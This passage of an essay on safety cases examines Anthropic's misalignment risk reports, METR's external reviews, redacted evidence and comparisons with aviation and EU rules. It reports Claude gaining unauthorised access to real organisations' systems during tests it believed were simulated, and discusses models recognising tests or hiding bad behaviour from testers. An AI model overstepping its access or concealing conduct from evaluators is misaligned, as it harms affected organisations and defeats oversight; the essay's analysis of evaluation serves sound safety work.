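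One false premise can also remove several protections at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. The test's isolation and the model's own caution, which a safety case might have counted as two safeguards, were probably not independent, because a model that believes everything is simulated has less reason to be careful. The models also ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

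### How Anthropic builds its case

The largest published arguments of this kind concern whole models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Another claim, that the list of threats is sufficient, corresponds to the hospital's judgement that its sub-claims are enough.

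Anthropic also lists limitations that work much like defeaters. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But the claims use words such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of rates, so it is hard to say what observation would refute them.

The independence problem comes up here too. Anthropic gives four lines of support for the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Two conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely", and the other two that it is "unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. One relies on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones. If models have been hiding bad behaviour from testers for several generations, both are wrong. The report also contains a review of the risk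 assessment by Claude, but Claude is one of Anthropic's own models, so its review provides little independent evidence that they can be trusted.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to a post on the blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also had to revise an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, because one of its classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months.

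### What METR agreed with, and why

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. These reviews are the best available test of whether outsiders can reproduce a developer's conclusions. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

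In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely.

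The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment case. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. A rating that depends on models' limited abilities also has to be reassessed for each more capable model.

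In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to other non-public data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, the possibility it had found missing in May.

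Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Letting a developer's expectations meet a threshold is a sensible precaution, because it allows a warning before the event. But it makes the threshold a poor test of a past claim, because outsiders can't observe what a company expected in July, whereas they could check a stated rate of improvement on a fixed set of tasks.

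In both May and October, METR reached the same rating as Anthropic, but for largely different reasons. Its agreement therefore supports Anthropic's ratings more than the arguments behind them. That is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show that the same kind of argument will lead to the right rating next time.

### Evidence the public can't see

Readers of the November assessment can't repeat METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

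Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, relied far less on undisclosed information. METR stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore proposes giving deep access to trusted evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The October review is a good argument for this, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made Jurkovic and colleagues think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

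The terms of access have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

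Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, which is some reason to trust METR anyway. But the objection that METR lacks authority still stands, because it can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

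A second review would help more than having the first reviewer, METR, promise to be independent. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and one of them could assess the same question from the same evidence without seeing METR's answer. The public would then learn whether the conclusion depends on the reviewer. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the redacted evidence so that a later reviewer could confirm that nobody had changed it.

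### What the rules require

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and neither deadline requires a company to state what would refute its safety claims.

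The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to that. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and describing the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are in effect a list of defeaters, although the code doesn't require a numerical bound or a fixed test for each one. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The public may see only a summary of the report.

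Aviation has stricter rules. An airliner can't carry passengers until a government authority has certified its design. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it, however unlikely the fault is. Engineers also have to look for events that could cause several failures at once, such as a burst tyre cutting two hydraulic lines. Testing can't establish such a low failure rate for software, so the standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of them.

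Even this system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. This result was a defeater for Boeing's assumption, but the investigation found that Boeing did not share it with the regulator, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

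### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

One of the British air force's Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without reading the reports.

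Independent challenge is a good answer to Leveson only if the challengers have the time, access and motivation to find problems. When they do, it seems to work. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers, for example, found that its safety case left basic terms undefined. In Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins, a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Staff found the transcripts containing a fourth only while gathering material for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

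Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a coherent safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write one by itself. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding by explaining the argument, predicting what would happen in new situations, and revising the argument when someone raises a defeater. They designed tests of this for a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, but nobody has taken them yet. They also found that customers like this company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers don't currently supply.

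The hospital could try a simple version of this before 1 March. A pharmacist from another hospital would invent ten faults, such as an order made by telephone or a misprinted formulary, and ask the managers which sub-claim each would break and who would notice. Any fault they couldn't match to a sub-claim would become a new defeater in the table.
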